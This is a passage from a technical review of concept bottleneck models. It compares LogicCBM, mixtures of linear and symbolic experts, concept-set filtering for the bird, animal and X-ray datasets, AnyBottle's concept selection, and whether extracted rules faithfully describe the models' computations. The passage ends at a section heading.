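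To test interventions on misclassified birds, the team corrected 4, 8 or 10 randomly chosen concepts in the ordinary CBMs, or half as many gates in LogicCBM, since each gate contains two concepts. LogicCBM turned the largest share of wrong answers into right ones, but the published chart's scale ends at 14%, so even that share was small. Correcting a gate also leaves its two concepts uncorrected in other gates. If "black wing" feeds three gates and a user corrects one of them, the other two keep the wrong value.

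Vemuri and colleagues also propose a measure called *Concept Correction Gain*. To compute it, they find the concept or gate whose weight differs most between the wrong class and the right one, correct it, and record how much the model's confidence in the right class rises. On birds, the average gain was 0.52 for LogicCBM and 0.21 for the linear CBM. These figures are upper limits on what a user could achieve, because finding the most misleading gate requires knowing the right answer. As published, the definition averages only over images that the correction fixes, so a model could score well even if corrections rarely worked.

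### Choosing the number and the form of the experts

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, describe task predictors by the number of experts and the form each expert takes. A standard CBM has one linear expert, CMR has several Boolean ones, and DCR corresponds to an unlimited number. They add two combinations that had been missing, one with several linear experts and one with several experts whose formulas are found by a search.

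Every formula is represented as an *expression tree*. The leaves are concepts or constants, and each inner node is an operator that acts on the nodes below it. The tree for 8 × sin(θ) + 10 has six nodes: +, ×, sin, θ, 8 and 10. The number of nodes is the main measure of how hard a formula is to read.

As in CMR, a selector network reads the input and gives each of the M experts a probability. The whole model is

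p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) × [ p(1 | x) p(y | c, t₁) + … + p(M | x) p(y | c, t_M) ]

Here p(c | x) is the concept predictor, p(m | x) is the selector's probability for expert m, and p(y | c, tₘ) is the prediction that expert m's tree makes from the concepts.

At test time the model draws one expert at random according to the selector's probabilities and uses only that expert. An expert with a probability of 0.2 would make the prediction one time in five, so the same photograph could get different answers. Training gradually makes the choice more clear-cut, which should make such differences rare.

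### Linear experts

In the linear version, each expert is a linear layer with its own weights for every class. Choosing a different expert therefore changes the formulas for all classes at once, whereas CMR keeps a separate rulebook for each class.

Training has two stages. The first fits the concept predictor, selector and experts together, with a small L1 penalty on the weights. The second sets every weight smaller than 0.000001 to zero and retrains the rest. De Santis and colleagues describe this as a way to get sparser equations, but it has almost no effect on the bird data. With one expert, the published counts imply that it removed about 47 of 22,400 weights.

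### Symbolic experts

In the symbolic version, the user specifies which operators the formulas may contain, and a program finds the formulas in three stages:

1. *Train with placeholders.* The concept predictor and selector learn together with M small neural networks, which stand in for the formulas. The selector thereby divides the training data into M parts.
2. *Search for formulas.* For each part, a program called PySR looks for a formula that reproduces the placeholder's predictions. It starts from 40 populations of 60 candidates, then repeatedly changes and recombines them, favouring those that are accurate and short.
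3. *Replace and adjust.* The formulas take the place of the networks. Further training adjusts their constants, the concept predictor and the selector, but leaves the structure of the formulas alone.

For classification, the team allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For predicting numbers, they added functions such as sine, logarithm and square root.

A user who wants different operators can repeat the search without repeating the first stage. De Santis and colleagues tested this on Pendulum, a set of generated images where the task is to predict the horizontal position of a pendulum's ball. The true formula is 8 sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle:

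| Permitted operators | Average error | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| +, − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, −, × | 2.12 | 19 |
| All | 0.46 | 6 |
| Placeholder network, for comparison | 0.46 | 706 |

A user who isn't comfortable with sines gets a formula that is three times as long and much less accurate. The three sets of operators represented hypothetical users, and nobody tested whether real people understood the formulas.

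### What the approximation results guarantee

De Santis and colleagues prove two results about what such mixtures can represent. The first concerns continuous functions and has two parts. First, a single expert can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if its formula may use addition, multiplication and one function that isn't a polynomial. This is the classic theorem that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, and the expert's formula may simply be a large neural network written out. Second, linear experts can also approximate any continuous function if there are enough of them, because each covers a small region, just as short straight lines can trace a curve. The number of experts needed depends on the function and has no upper limit.

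The second result bounds the error. If the target function is smooth, the experts are polynomials of degree at most k, and M experts divide the range of n concepts into regions of equal size, then the error is at most a constant divided by M^((k+1)/n). For linear experts, k is 1, so halving the bound requires 2^(n/2) times as many experts. That is twice as many for two concepts and about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many for the 112 bird concepts.

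The bound is therefore useful for small numerical problems like Pendulum, but it has no practical use for bird classification. De Santis and colleagues also note that their training does not make the selector divide the data evenly. Neither result shows that training will find the experts whose existence it guarantees.

### Accuracy as the number of experts grows

The experiments cover nine datasets, five for classification and four for predicting numbers. The classification tasks are birds, animals, shortened versions of both with most concepts removed, and CIFAR10, with automatically generated concepts for its ten classes. All the concept-based models learned their task predictors from true concept labels and rounded yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1, which limits leakage through the scores. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over repeated runs, with the number of experts in brackets:

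| Model | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 97.6 | 97.6 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Linear (1), a standard CBM | 97.6 | 74.2 | 68.6 | 54.6 | 81.5 |
| Linear (2) | 97.6 | 97.3 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 85.5 |
| Linear (5) | 97.5 | 97.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 85.6 |
| Symbolic (1) | 97.0 | 74.4 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 78.6 |
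| Symbolic (2) | 97.0 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 84.5 |
| Symbolic (5) | 97.2 | 96.9 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| CMR (1) | 95.3 | 74.1 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| CMR (2) | 96.4 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 61.0 | 9.8 |
| CMR (5) | 96.5 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 13.6 |
| DCR | 26.0 | 96.6 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 17.2 |

A second linear expert helps most when concepts are missing, and further experts add little. With nine animal concepts, a second expert raises accuracy from 74% to 97%. Those nine concepts can't separate all 50 species because some species share the same values. With two experts, the selector can use the image to distinguish these species and pick the expert that gives the correct species a higher score.

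So the extra 23 points come through the selector, which is a side channel, as in CMR. The formulas show how much "stripes" or "paws" counts towards each species, but they can't explain why the model chose one of two species that are identical on all nine concepts. De Santis and colleagues list the unexplained selector as a limitation, and it affects exactly the predictions that the second expert was added to fix.

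Several experts are easier to justify when the task has several formulas. One of the numerical datasets shows two handwritten digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and the task is to give the result. The digits are concepts but the sign isn't, so the selector has to read it from the image. With four experts, the symbolic version found the exact formulas for multiplication, division and addition, but for subtraction it found "first digit minus 0.83 times second digit". In a similar test on school maths problems in text form, it found all four underlying formulas, and its average error fell from 5.1 with one expert to 1.4 with four. A fifth expert didn't help. Here a reader can judge whether the chosen formula suits the problem.

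On Pendulum, adding linear experts keeps reducing the error, from 3.04 with one to 0.72 with five, as expected when straight lines approximate a sine curve. A single symbolic expert lowers it further, to 0.33. Its formulas average 13 nodes, while the true formula has six, so it doesn't find the true formula in every run.

### Where the 65% comes from

De Santis and colleagues claim that algebraic formulas outperform Boolean logic by "up to +65%" when there are many concepts, but they don't say which dataset or models they compared. The figure must be in percentage points, because the relative gains on the large concept sets run to several hundred percent. The closest match in their results is on CIFAR10, where one symbolic expert scored 78.6% and the best version of CMR scored 13.6%, a difference of 65.0 points. It is only a guess that they meant this comparison, because other pairs give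 larger gaps. On birds, five linear experts beat the best CMR by almost 70 points, and on CIFAR10, three linear experts beat it by 72.

In these experiments, CMR is about as accurate on birds as random guessing among 200 species. The team attributes this to rules that join many concepts with AND, since one wrong concept makes the whole rule false. The concept predictor was right on about 95% of bird concepts. If its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right for only about 0.4% of photographs. A weighted sum is less sensitive to such errors, because one wrong concept only shifts the score.

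To check this explanation, the team trained the models on random subsets of the bird and CIFAR10 concepts. As the subsets grew, CMR and DCR became less accurate and the linear models more accurate. This supports the explanation well, but it is evidence against long ANDs, not Boolean rules in general. CMR is designed to list everything its examples have in common, and DCR with a high temperature also keeps nearly all concepts. Under the same assumptions, a rule with four terms would hold about 81% of the time. The entropy-based network produces rules of about that length from 108 bird concepts, but De Santis and colleagues left both it and the expert mixture of Ghosh and colleagues out of the comparison.

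Interventions gave similar results. The team added slight noise to the inputs and replaced a growing share of the concepts with their true values. On the numerical tasks, the error of the symbolic experts fell to nearly zero once all concepts were correct. On classification, linear experts responded best among the models with a fixed list of formulas. The team also tested LICEM, a linear counterpart of DCR that generates new weights for every input, under much stronger noise. Its errors stayed high even with every concept corrected, because the noise had also corrupted the weights. With a fixed list of formulas, noise can only make the selector pick the wrong one, which limits the damage.

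### Reading a formula over all concepts

One of the published linear formulas gives the score for "squirrel" from the nine animal concepts. Rounded, it is

0.46 − 8.37 black + 4.45 grey − 1.21 stripes − 5.63 hairless − 1.70 flippers + 1.88 paws − 3.83 plains − 4.67 fierce + 2.33 solitary

An animal that is grey and solitary and has paws scores 9.12 on the formula for squirrel. The model picks the species with the highest score, so a reader needs the other 49 formulas to interpret that number. A reader could check an invented logical rule for squirrel, "grey AND paws AND NOT fierce", against a photograph in a few seconds. But if the concept predictor misses the grey fur, the rule fails outright, while the formula still gives 4.67 and may still rank squirrel first.

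The symbolic version's squirrel formula is also a weighted sum of all nine concepts, with different weights, so it is no shorter. Its Laysan albatross formula uses 22 concepts and multiplies some of them together, so the effect of one concept depends on several others.

With all 112 bird concepts, each linear formula has 338 nodes, compared with about five for a three-term rule with one NOT. Two experts for 200 species contain about 45,000 numbers. A model this large is hard to inspect in practice, even though, as De Santis and colleagues stress, people can inspect a finite list of formulas in finite time. Their published node counts understate the size of large mixtures. Five full linear experts for birds should have about 338,000 nodes, but the table gives 89,130, apparently because the count leaves out formulas the model never used.

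The formulas are most useful on tasks like Pendulum, where a few operators can describe the whole relationship and a Boolean rule cannot. The choice is harder for birds, because the linear experts tolerate wrong concepts by spreading the decision over many weights, and a formula restricted to three or four concepts would lose some of that tolerance. A fair test against short rules would limit both to the same number of concepts and use a selector that readers can inspect.

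## How the concept sets were filtered and reduced

The number of concepts in a rule or formula depends partly on decisions that researchers make before they train anything. They can remove a concept at several stages, with different consequences:

| Stage | Example | Can the model still use the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, while preparing the data | The cut from 312 bird attributes to 112 | No |
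| During training, through a sparsity penalty | The entropy penalty | Slightly, because a concept below the relevance cut-off still reaches the network with a reduced score |
| After training, for one explanation | The percentile search | Yes, since only the printed rule omits it |

A reader can't tell from a rule alone why a concept is missing from it. Deletions made before training are the hardest to notice because the finished model has no record of them.

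### From 312 bird attributes to 112 or 108

After the majority vote within each species, Koh and colleagues dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species.

A species has about 59 photographs on average. Suppose crowd workers marked "striped wing" in 25 photographs of one species. That is only 42%, so the vote makes the attribute absent in all 59, including the 25 where a worker saw it. The number of labels that change depends on how close the vote is:

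| Photographs marked "striped wing" | Share | Value for all 59 | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | Absent | 25 |
| 30 | 51% | Present | 29 |
| 55 | 93% | Present | 4 |

Majority voting can remove even a common attribute. If workers marked an attribute in 40% of every species' photographs, it would appear in about 4,700 photographs but would not have a majority in any species, so the ten-species minimum would exclude it.

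The minimum also removes the most distinctive features, such as a marking found on every member of one species and on no other bird, which would be ideal for a one-term rule. Every remaining attribute belongs to at least ten species, so no single concept can identify a species unless it is negated. This may be one reason the rule for the black-billed cuckoo combines two ordinary attributes, a grey leg and a brown crown.

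Koh and colleagues ended up with 112 attributes, the number that later papers usually cite. Barbiero and colleagues describe the same procedure and credit it to them, but ended up with 108. Neither group explains the difference. Their slightly different thresholds can't explain the smaller number. Koh and colleagues require an attribute in more than half of a species' photographs, while Barbiero and colleagues require it in at least half. The looser requirement can only add species to an attribute, so on the same photographs it would leave at least 112 attributes. Neither group specifies exactly which photographs it used in the vote, or how it counted photographs where the body part is hidden. Either choice could push a few borderline attributes below ten species.

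The difference of four concepts matters less than the variation across the field. Ghosh and colleagues reused the list of 108, CMR and the Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts used 112, and LogicCBM used all 312. Comparing bird accuracies from different papers therefore often means comparing models with different inputs.

### Labels that work as a lookup table

The vote gives all photographs of a species the same row of zeros and ones, so every test photograph has a row that also occurs in the training data. Predicting the species from the true labels is therefore close to looking up a row in a table, and success at this step is weak evidence of how a model would handle an unusual bird.

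This changes the meaning of rule accuracy, because a rule applied to the true labels accepts either every photograph of a species or none. Its F1 score is 1 if it accepts only the right species, but falls to 0.67 if it also accepts one other species with equally many photographs, since its precision is then 1/2.

Barbiero and colleagues tested their rules on predicted concepts and got an average F1 score of 95.24%. The rules could score below 100% only if the concept predictor's output differed from the species' row, or if a rule didn't fit exactly one row. The score therefore measures how well the predictor reproduces each species' typical attributes and how well the rules distinguish one species' row from another's, but not whether the rules are true of the individual birds in the photographs.

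In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, species-level labels agreed with workers' labels for individual photographs 82% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each term of a four-term rule, the whole rule would match the workers' labels on only about 45% of the species' photographs. It would probably match the actual birds more often, since some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes.

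The vote also makes interventions look more useful, because each correction copies a value from the species' row. If the oracle marks an attribute shared by only ten species as present, that one correction narrows 200 candidates to ten. A person looking at the photograph might answer differently. For the species with 25 striped wings, a user who sees the stripes and sets "striped wing" to 1 contradicts the row that the task predictor learned, which could turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

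It is also unclear how Koh and colleagues handled hidden body parts. They write in the main text that they corrected a concept only if it was visible, but in the appendix that they set hidden concepts to 0, whatever the species' row contained. If they set them to 0, some corrections moved the input away from the right species, which would have reduced the measured benefit.

The knee X-ray experiment is better evidence for interventions because each image has its own concept labels, which can differ between two knees with the same arthritis grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

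### Removing concepts that are rare or hard to recognise

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues dropped any concept that had the same value in at least 95% of the training images. In practice, that value was "absent". This reduced the 18 clinical concepts to 10, removing all those for cysts, calcium deposits in the cartilage, and attrition (wearing away of the bone). They explain that these signs had too few positive examples for the network to learn, and that including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

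However, the training set had 21,340 images, so a sign could appear in about 1,000 of them and still fail the test. The signs were rare in the data partly because radiologists had assessed most of them only in patients with at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point, and the research team filled in zeros for everyone else.

Ghosh and colleagues instead filter concepts by how well the concept predictor detects them, with a threshold of 0.7 for accuracy or AUROC on validation data. They use this threshold in all their experiments and give no reason for it.

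The threshold keeps attributes that the model can't recognise out of the rules. Without it, a rule could contain "curved beak" even if the score behind it had little to do with beaks. Their method runs this risk because it reads the concepts from a network that learned only the classes. When Koh and colleagues read bird concepts from an ordinary network with a linear classifier, the average F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for a CBM.

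Still, 0.7 is a low threshold for a rule with several terms. If four concepts were each right for 70% of images and their errors were independent, all four would be right for 24% of images.

The choice between accuracy and AUROC also matters, because for rare concepts a threshold on accuracy screens out almost no useless predictors. If a bird attribute is present in exactly ten of 200 equally common species, a predictor that always outputs "absent" has an accuracy of 95% and passes easily. Its AUROC is only 0.5, so it would fail under that measure.

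AUROC has the opposite problem, because it can exclude a rare but decisive sign. Suppose a sign on X-rays always means disease. The concept predictor recognises a third of the cases with certainty, but can't tell the other two thirds from images without the sign. For the clear cases, it always ranks an image with the sign above one without it, and for the rest it does so half of the time. Its AUROC is therefore

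1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67

The sign fails the test, even though a high score for it would be excellent evidence of disease. No expert could then use it in a rule. The residual might still detect the sign, since it uses the whole embedding, but the user would get no explanation.

These are the concept sets before the 0.7 threshold:

| Dataset | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
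| Birds (CUB-200) | 108 | Crowd workers, followed by the species vote |
| Animals (AwA2) | 85 | Attributes supplied with the dataset |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000 and ISIC) | 8 | A separate collection of labelled lesions |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 107 in the team's separate chest X-ray paper | Software that extracts body parts and findings from radiologists' reports |

The threshold affects these sets very differently. Losing one of 108 overlapping bird attributes may not matter, but losing one of eight skin concepts could remove an entire diagnostic sign. The chest X-ray labels also depend on what radiologists chose to write down, because the software can't extract a finding from a report that doesn't mention it, even if the finding is visible in the image.

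The concept predictor takes the black box's embeddings as input, so two black boxes can also have different concept sets for the same images. This could explain some of the differences between the ResNet and vision transformer rules.

### Selecting concepts by their use to the task

Neither the species vote nor the 0.7 threshold depends on whether a concept helps predict the class. Knab and colleagues describe the aim as a concept set that is sufficient for the task but small enough for people to inspect. Some recent methods pursue this aim directly by selecting concepts from a large pool based on their contribution to the prediction.

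Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, take their pool from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that learns to rewrite an embedding as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The features have no names at first, so AnyBottle needs no concept labels. It does need a *teacher*, usually a small ordinary network that classifies the same embeddings. AnyBottle then builds a linear *student* by adding one feature at a time:

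1. It fits the features selected so far to the teacher's outputs and finds the inputs with the largest remaining errors.
2. For each of these inputs, it looks for *blind spots*, which are parts of the image or text that matter to the teacher but not to the student.
3. It makes a shortlist of features that are active in the blind spots.
4. It adds the feature on the shortlist that best matches the remaining errors, and retrains the student.

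The score in the last step is

s = |c · R| / ‖c‖

Here c lists the feature's activation for every input, R lists the remaining errors, c · R is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖c‖ is the length of c, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (With several classes, the method combines the results for all of them.) In an invented example with three photographs and one class, the remaining errors are 2, −1 and −1:

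| Activations of the feature | c · R | ‖c‖ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |

The first two features get the same score because dividing by the length cancels differences in strength. The last feature is equally active everywhere, so it can't explain why the student is wrong about particular photographs.

The selection stops when the student is nearly as accurate as the teacher, when several rounds bring no improvement, when no useful candidate remains, or when it reaches a fixed limit. AnyBottle names the features only after this selection. An automated agent can propose a name by testing how a feature responds to edited images, which would be impractical for thousands of features. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names.

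On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the active features of the same autoencoder. On the sixth, which covers seven kinds of skin lesion, it needed about half of the active features. AnyBottle matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on most of the datasets.

To find out which steps matter, the team removed them one after another and averaged the results over the image datasets:

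| Selection method | Concepts | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 145.0 | −0.4 points |
| Without the filter on the shortlist | 165.7 | −0.9 points |
| Also without the search for blind spots | 190.5 | −1.3 points |
| Random selection | 231.3 | −2.1 points |

Every step helps, but random selection did surprisingly well, coming within two points of the full method when it used 60% more concepts. This suggests that many features in the pool can replace one another, and that much of the reduction comes from this redundancy rather than from careful selection. The full method also chose more coherent concepts, meaning that the inputs that activate a concept most strongly have more in common.

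AnyBottle selects concepts that bring the student closer to the teacher, so it will reproduce a shortcut that the teacher relies on. Stammer and colleagues argue that a short list of concepts makes such shortcuts easier to spot. They also disclose that they used AI tools to write code for AnyBottle and the competing methods, and did not systematically test all of it. The student is a linear layer, so it produces no rules, but they suggest replacing it with a logic-based predictor such as LogicCBM.

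Stammer and colleagues also describe several related methods. UCBM (2025) uses input-dependent gates to keep the number of concepts small. CT-CBM (2025), a method for text, ranks candidate concepts by importance and stops adding them when a residual branch levels off. Matryoshka CBM (2026) orders an existing list of concepts so that one model can work with several list lengths.

### Accuracy against the number of concepts

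The table compares large and small concept sets for the same task. The text results come from Stammer and colleagues, who used the full autoencoder as the large set and AnyBottle's selection as the small one. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The animal and bird results come from De Santis and colleagues and are for a standard CBM with one linear layer.

| Task | Large set | Accuracy | Small set | Accuracy |
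|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, trained teacher | 31,477 | 90.42% | 94 | 90.36% |
| Medical sentences, trained teacher | 25,893 | 73.58% | 100 | 76.03% |
| News topics, untrained teacher | 9,710 | 88.25% | 30 | 70.50% |
| Medical sentences, untrained teacher | 7,853 | 70.92% | 23 | 43.81% |
| Animals | 85 | 97.6% | 9 | 74.2% |
| Birds | 112 | 68.6% | 22 | 54.6% |

With a trained teacher, AnyBottle removed more than 99% of the concepts without a measurable loss of accuracy. The smaller set even improved accuracy on medical sentences, where the task is to identify a sentence's role in an abstract. Extra concepts also reduced accuracy on the knee X-rays.

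The large losses with an untrained teacher may come from poorly chosen concepts rather than from having only 23 or 30 of them. This teacher takes its answers directly from a language model's next-word predictions, and its accuracy was only about 70% on news and 28% on medical sentences. AnyBottle uses the teacher both to choose concepts and to decide when to stop, so a poor teacher can lead to a poor selection, and a different set of 30 concepts might have done much better.

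The number of concepts isn't the only cause of the losses on animals either. Nine yes-or-no concepts allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, enough to give each of 50 species its own, so a different set of nine could have worked better. Eight concepts would be enough in principle for 200 bird species, since 2⁸ = 256.

But such a minimal set would be fragile, because one wrongly predicted concept could change the predicted species. Extra concepts guard against this in a linear model, but not in CMR and DCR, whose rules join many concepts with AND. Both lost accuracy as the concept set grew in tests by De Santis and colleagues. The best number of concepts therefore depends on the task predictor as well as the task.

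Yes-or-no concepts also carry less information than AnyBottle's continuous activations. When Stammer and colleagues switched to discrete values, they usually needed larger sets to reach the same accuracy. The 94 concepts for news topics are therefore not equivalent to 94 terms in a Boolean rule.

### How many concepts one prediction uses

A model with 100 concepts may need only a few of them for an easy image. AnyBottle uses *nested dropout* to train the model to predict from any number of concepts. At each step of the final training, it picks a random number l, keeps the first l concepts in the order they were selected, and sets the rest to zero. At test time, the model can add concepts one by one and stop once its confidence in a class passes a threshold.

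In the published examples, the model needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and three on one of a boxer dog. On a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. These are individual cases, and high confidence after two concepts doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Stammer and colleagues report the smallest number of concepts needed across a whole dataset to reach a given share of the model's full accuracy. On three of the image datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of full accuracy. The skin lesion dataset needed 135 concepts to reach 90%, and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

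These counts differ from the rule lengths of Ghosh and colleagues. Their percentile search shortens the concept list only after the expert has used all the concepts. AnyBottle's student trains on shortened lists, and when it stops early, the remaining concepts do not affect its prediction.

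## Whether the rules describe what the model computes

Few printed rules come with a guarantee, like AnyBottle's, that no unlisted concept affected the prediction. A rule can misdescribe a model in four ways:

- The model may compute with unrounded (*soft*) scores, while the rule contains only zeros and ones.
- The rule may name concepts that are enough for the prediction, although the model also relied on others.
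- A neural network may have chosen the rule for reasons that a user can't see.
- The concept scores may carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest.

The systems differ in which of these problems they have:

| System | Soft scores behind a Boolean rule | Enough, but not all the model used | Opaque choice of rule | Scores that carry more than their names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | Yes | Yes, since the rule omits weaker concepts | No, one rule per class | Yes |
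| Mixture of interpretable experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the selectors read only concepts | Yes |
| Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) | Slightly, because the printed rule is a rounded version | No | Yes | Yes, unless it rounds the scores |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) | No, if it rounds the scores | No | Yes | Less, if it rounds the scores |
| LogicCBM | Yes | Yes, if a user reads one gate as the reason | No selector | Yes |
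| Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts (M-CBE) | No, the formula makes the prediction | No | Yes | Less, if it rounds the scores |

### Soft scores and Boolean rules

Extracting a rule from an entropy-based network loses information, because the procedure rounds the scores and leaves out concepts with a rescaled relevance below 0.5, even though the network still uses those concepts at reduced strength.

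In an invented example, "black wing" (c₁) and "black beak" (c₂) feed a single hidden neuron with weights of 4 and 3.44 and a constant of −3. The temperature is 0.7. With only one neuron, each concept's norm is the size of its weight, so the rescaled relevance of "black beak" is

exp( −(4 − 3.44)/0.7 ) = exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45

This is just below the cut-off, so the rule omits the beak. The neuron still computes

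h = 4c₁ + 0.45 × 3.44c₂ − 3 ≈ 4c₁ + 1.55c₂ − 3

Suppose the network answers "crow" whenever h is positive:

| Photograph | Black wing | Black beak | Row of the truth table | h | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | Black wing = 1 | −0.45 | not crow |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | Black wing = 1 | 0.79 | crow |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | Black wing = 1 | 0.75 | crow |

The rule "black wing" accepts all three photographs, but the network rejects A. Photographs A and B differ only in the beak, which the rule omits. A and C differ in how high their wing scores are, so they would share a row even if the rule included the beak. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when different scores end up in the same row. Separate concepts for "dark wing" and "jet-black wing" might separate A from C, but not A from B.

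Giving the network rounded scores would fix this example, because h would be 1 for a black wing alone and 2.55 for a black wing and beak. But rounding doesn't work in every case. With a constant of −5, h would be −1 for the wing alone and 0.55 for both, so the answer would depend on the beak even though the rule doesn't include it.

On birds, Barbiero and colleagues measured a fidelity of almost 100%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found far lower values when the concepts don't fully determine the class. They used handwritten digits described by measurements such as thickness and slant, birds with only 45 of the 112 concepts, and intensive-care patients described by 18 categories of organ failure. All figures are percentages:

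| | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the entropy-based network | 52.26 | 65.23 | 83.34 |
| Accuracy of its rules | 25.01 | 42.37 | 68.94 |
| Fidelity of its rules | 77.81 | 46.87 | 56.11 |
| Accuracy of a decision tree | 48.42 | 55.59 | 83.05 |

Ragkousis and Parbhoo explain that the rules lack concepts they need, so the rules for several classes can accept the same input. The two fidelity figures for birds may not be comparable, because the papers may combine the 200 species differently. The figure for patients is harder to dismiss, because there are only two outcomes and a coin toss would match the network's prediction half of the time.

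One solution is to use the rule itself to make the prediction. A decision tree does this, and in this comparison it lost about ten points of accuracy on birds, four on digits and almost none on patients. CMR and M-CBE also compute the class with the rule or formula they print. DCR computes it with a fuzzy rule and prints a rounded version, which almost always gives the same answer.

### Concepts that suffice and concepts the model relied on

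For each image, Ghosh and colleagues search for a short list of concepts that reproduces the expert's prediction when all other concepts are set to zero. The list is sufficient for the prediction under that condition, but the prediction may not have depended on it, because other concepts may also have been sufficient.

Suppose an expert answers "crow" whenever this score is positive:

3 × black wing + 2.9 × long tail − 2

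A bird with both features scores 3.9. The search keeps "black wing", sets "long tail" to 0 and gets a score of 1, which is still "crow", so it prints the rule "black wing". But if a user sets "black wing" to 0 and leaves "long tail" unchanged, the score is 0.9 and the answer is still "crow". "Black wing" is sufficient but not necessary, and "long tail" would have been an equally valid rule. The printed rule names only one of the two concepts a user would have to change to correct a wrong "crow".

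A test of necessity sets the named concepts to zero and leaves the others unchanged. When Ghosh and colleagues did this to ten bird concepts, accuracy dropped by 53%, but the experts still classified roughly 40% of the photographs correctly. For those photographs, the ten concepts were either unnecessary or already absent. An average over a dataset also doesn't show which individual rules omit something important.

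The problem is smaller when the rule makes the prediction. If CMR applies "black wing AND NOT curved beak", that rule is true exactly when both conditions hold, whatever the values of the other concepts. However, changing a concept can also lead CMR to select a different rule.

Whether rules help people understand a model is a separate question. The survey by Jain and colleagues measured which explanations of text classifiers readers prefer, not whether readers can predict the model's next answer or find the concept that needs correcting. The intervention experiments on these systems don't answer the question either, because a program supplied the corrections from the true labels. A direct test would give one group the concept scores and another group the scores and the rule, then compare how well the groups do these tasks.

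### How the selector can do all the work

A rule that computes the answer explains little if an uninterpretable network decides which rule to apply. In the extreme case, a model has only two rules, "always yes" and "always no", so the network's choice of rule is the answer. Debot and colleagues use the same construction, with three rules, to prove that CMR can match any yes-or-no classifier.

It matters what the selector reads. Suppose a crow and a blackbird have the same concept scores, and the model has to decide whether each is a crow:

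| Photograph | Black wing | Curved beak | Choice of a selector that reads concepts | Choice of a selector that reads the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0 | always yes | always yes |
| Blackbird | 1 | 0 | always yes | always no |

The selector that reads the image can tell the two birds apart, but the user sees no reason for the difference.

Restricting the selector to concepts closes this side channel, but users still can't see how it chooses a rule. With the same two rules, a selector that reads two concepts could choose "always yes" when exactly one of them is present and "always no" otherwise. The model would then compute exclusive OR, although neither printed rule would mention a concept. With two rounded concepts, a user could discover this by trying all four combinations, but a hundred concepts have too many combinations to try.

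Only the mixture of interpretable experts always restricts its selectors to concepts, and its residual still reads the image's embedding.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) counts both DCR and CMR as side-channel models. Its example of the problem is a DCR rule that requires five concepts, all of them present in the input. The rule gives the right answer, but so would a rule that required only two of these concepts, one, or none, and a user can't tell why the network produced the long one.

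#### Measuring the side channel

Debot and Marra describe all such models with one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)

Here x is the input, y the class, c the concepts and z whatever passes through the side channel, and the sum runs over all values of c and z. In CMR, z is the choice of rule, and in DCR it is the rule itself. To switch off the side channel, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that doesn't depend on the input, which they call *bottleneck mode*. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the model predicts the same class with the side channel on as in bottleneck mode.

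The simplest choice for p(z) is the average of p(z | x) over the training data. This can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model with the rules "always yes" and "always no" picks "always yes" for 30% of photographs. In bottleneck mode, every photograph gets a probability of 0.3 for "yes", so the answer is always "no". The two modes agree on 70% of the photographs even though the concepts play no part in the prediction. For a bird species that makes up 0.5% of the data, agreement could be 99.5%. Debot and Marra avoid this problem for sums of digits with a stricter version that covers all the possible sums together.

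Averaging can also give a good rulebook a low score. Suppose CMR has five correct rules for a sum of 4, one for each pair of digits, and the selector uses them equally often. For the digits 1 and 3, only one rule is true, so bottleneck mode gives the sum 4 a probability of 0.2 and rejects it. A reader with the same rulebook would get the right answer by checking whether any of the five rules holds. Debot and Marra therefore let CMR combine all its rules with OR in bottleneck mode when they train it to use the side channel less. They appear to have used averages for models trained without this goal, so averaging may partly explain CMR's low scores in those cases.

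The score also has sampling error. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The inequality they cite gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the interval should be about 56% to 64%.

#### Training a model to use its side channel less

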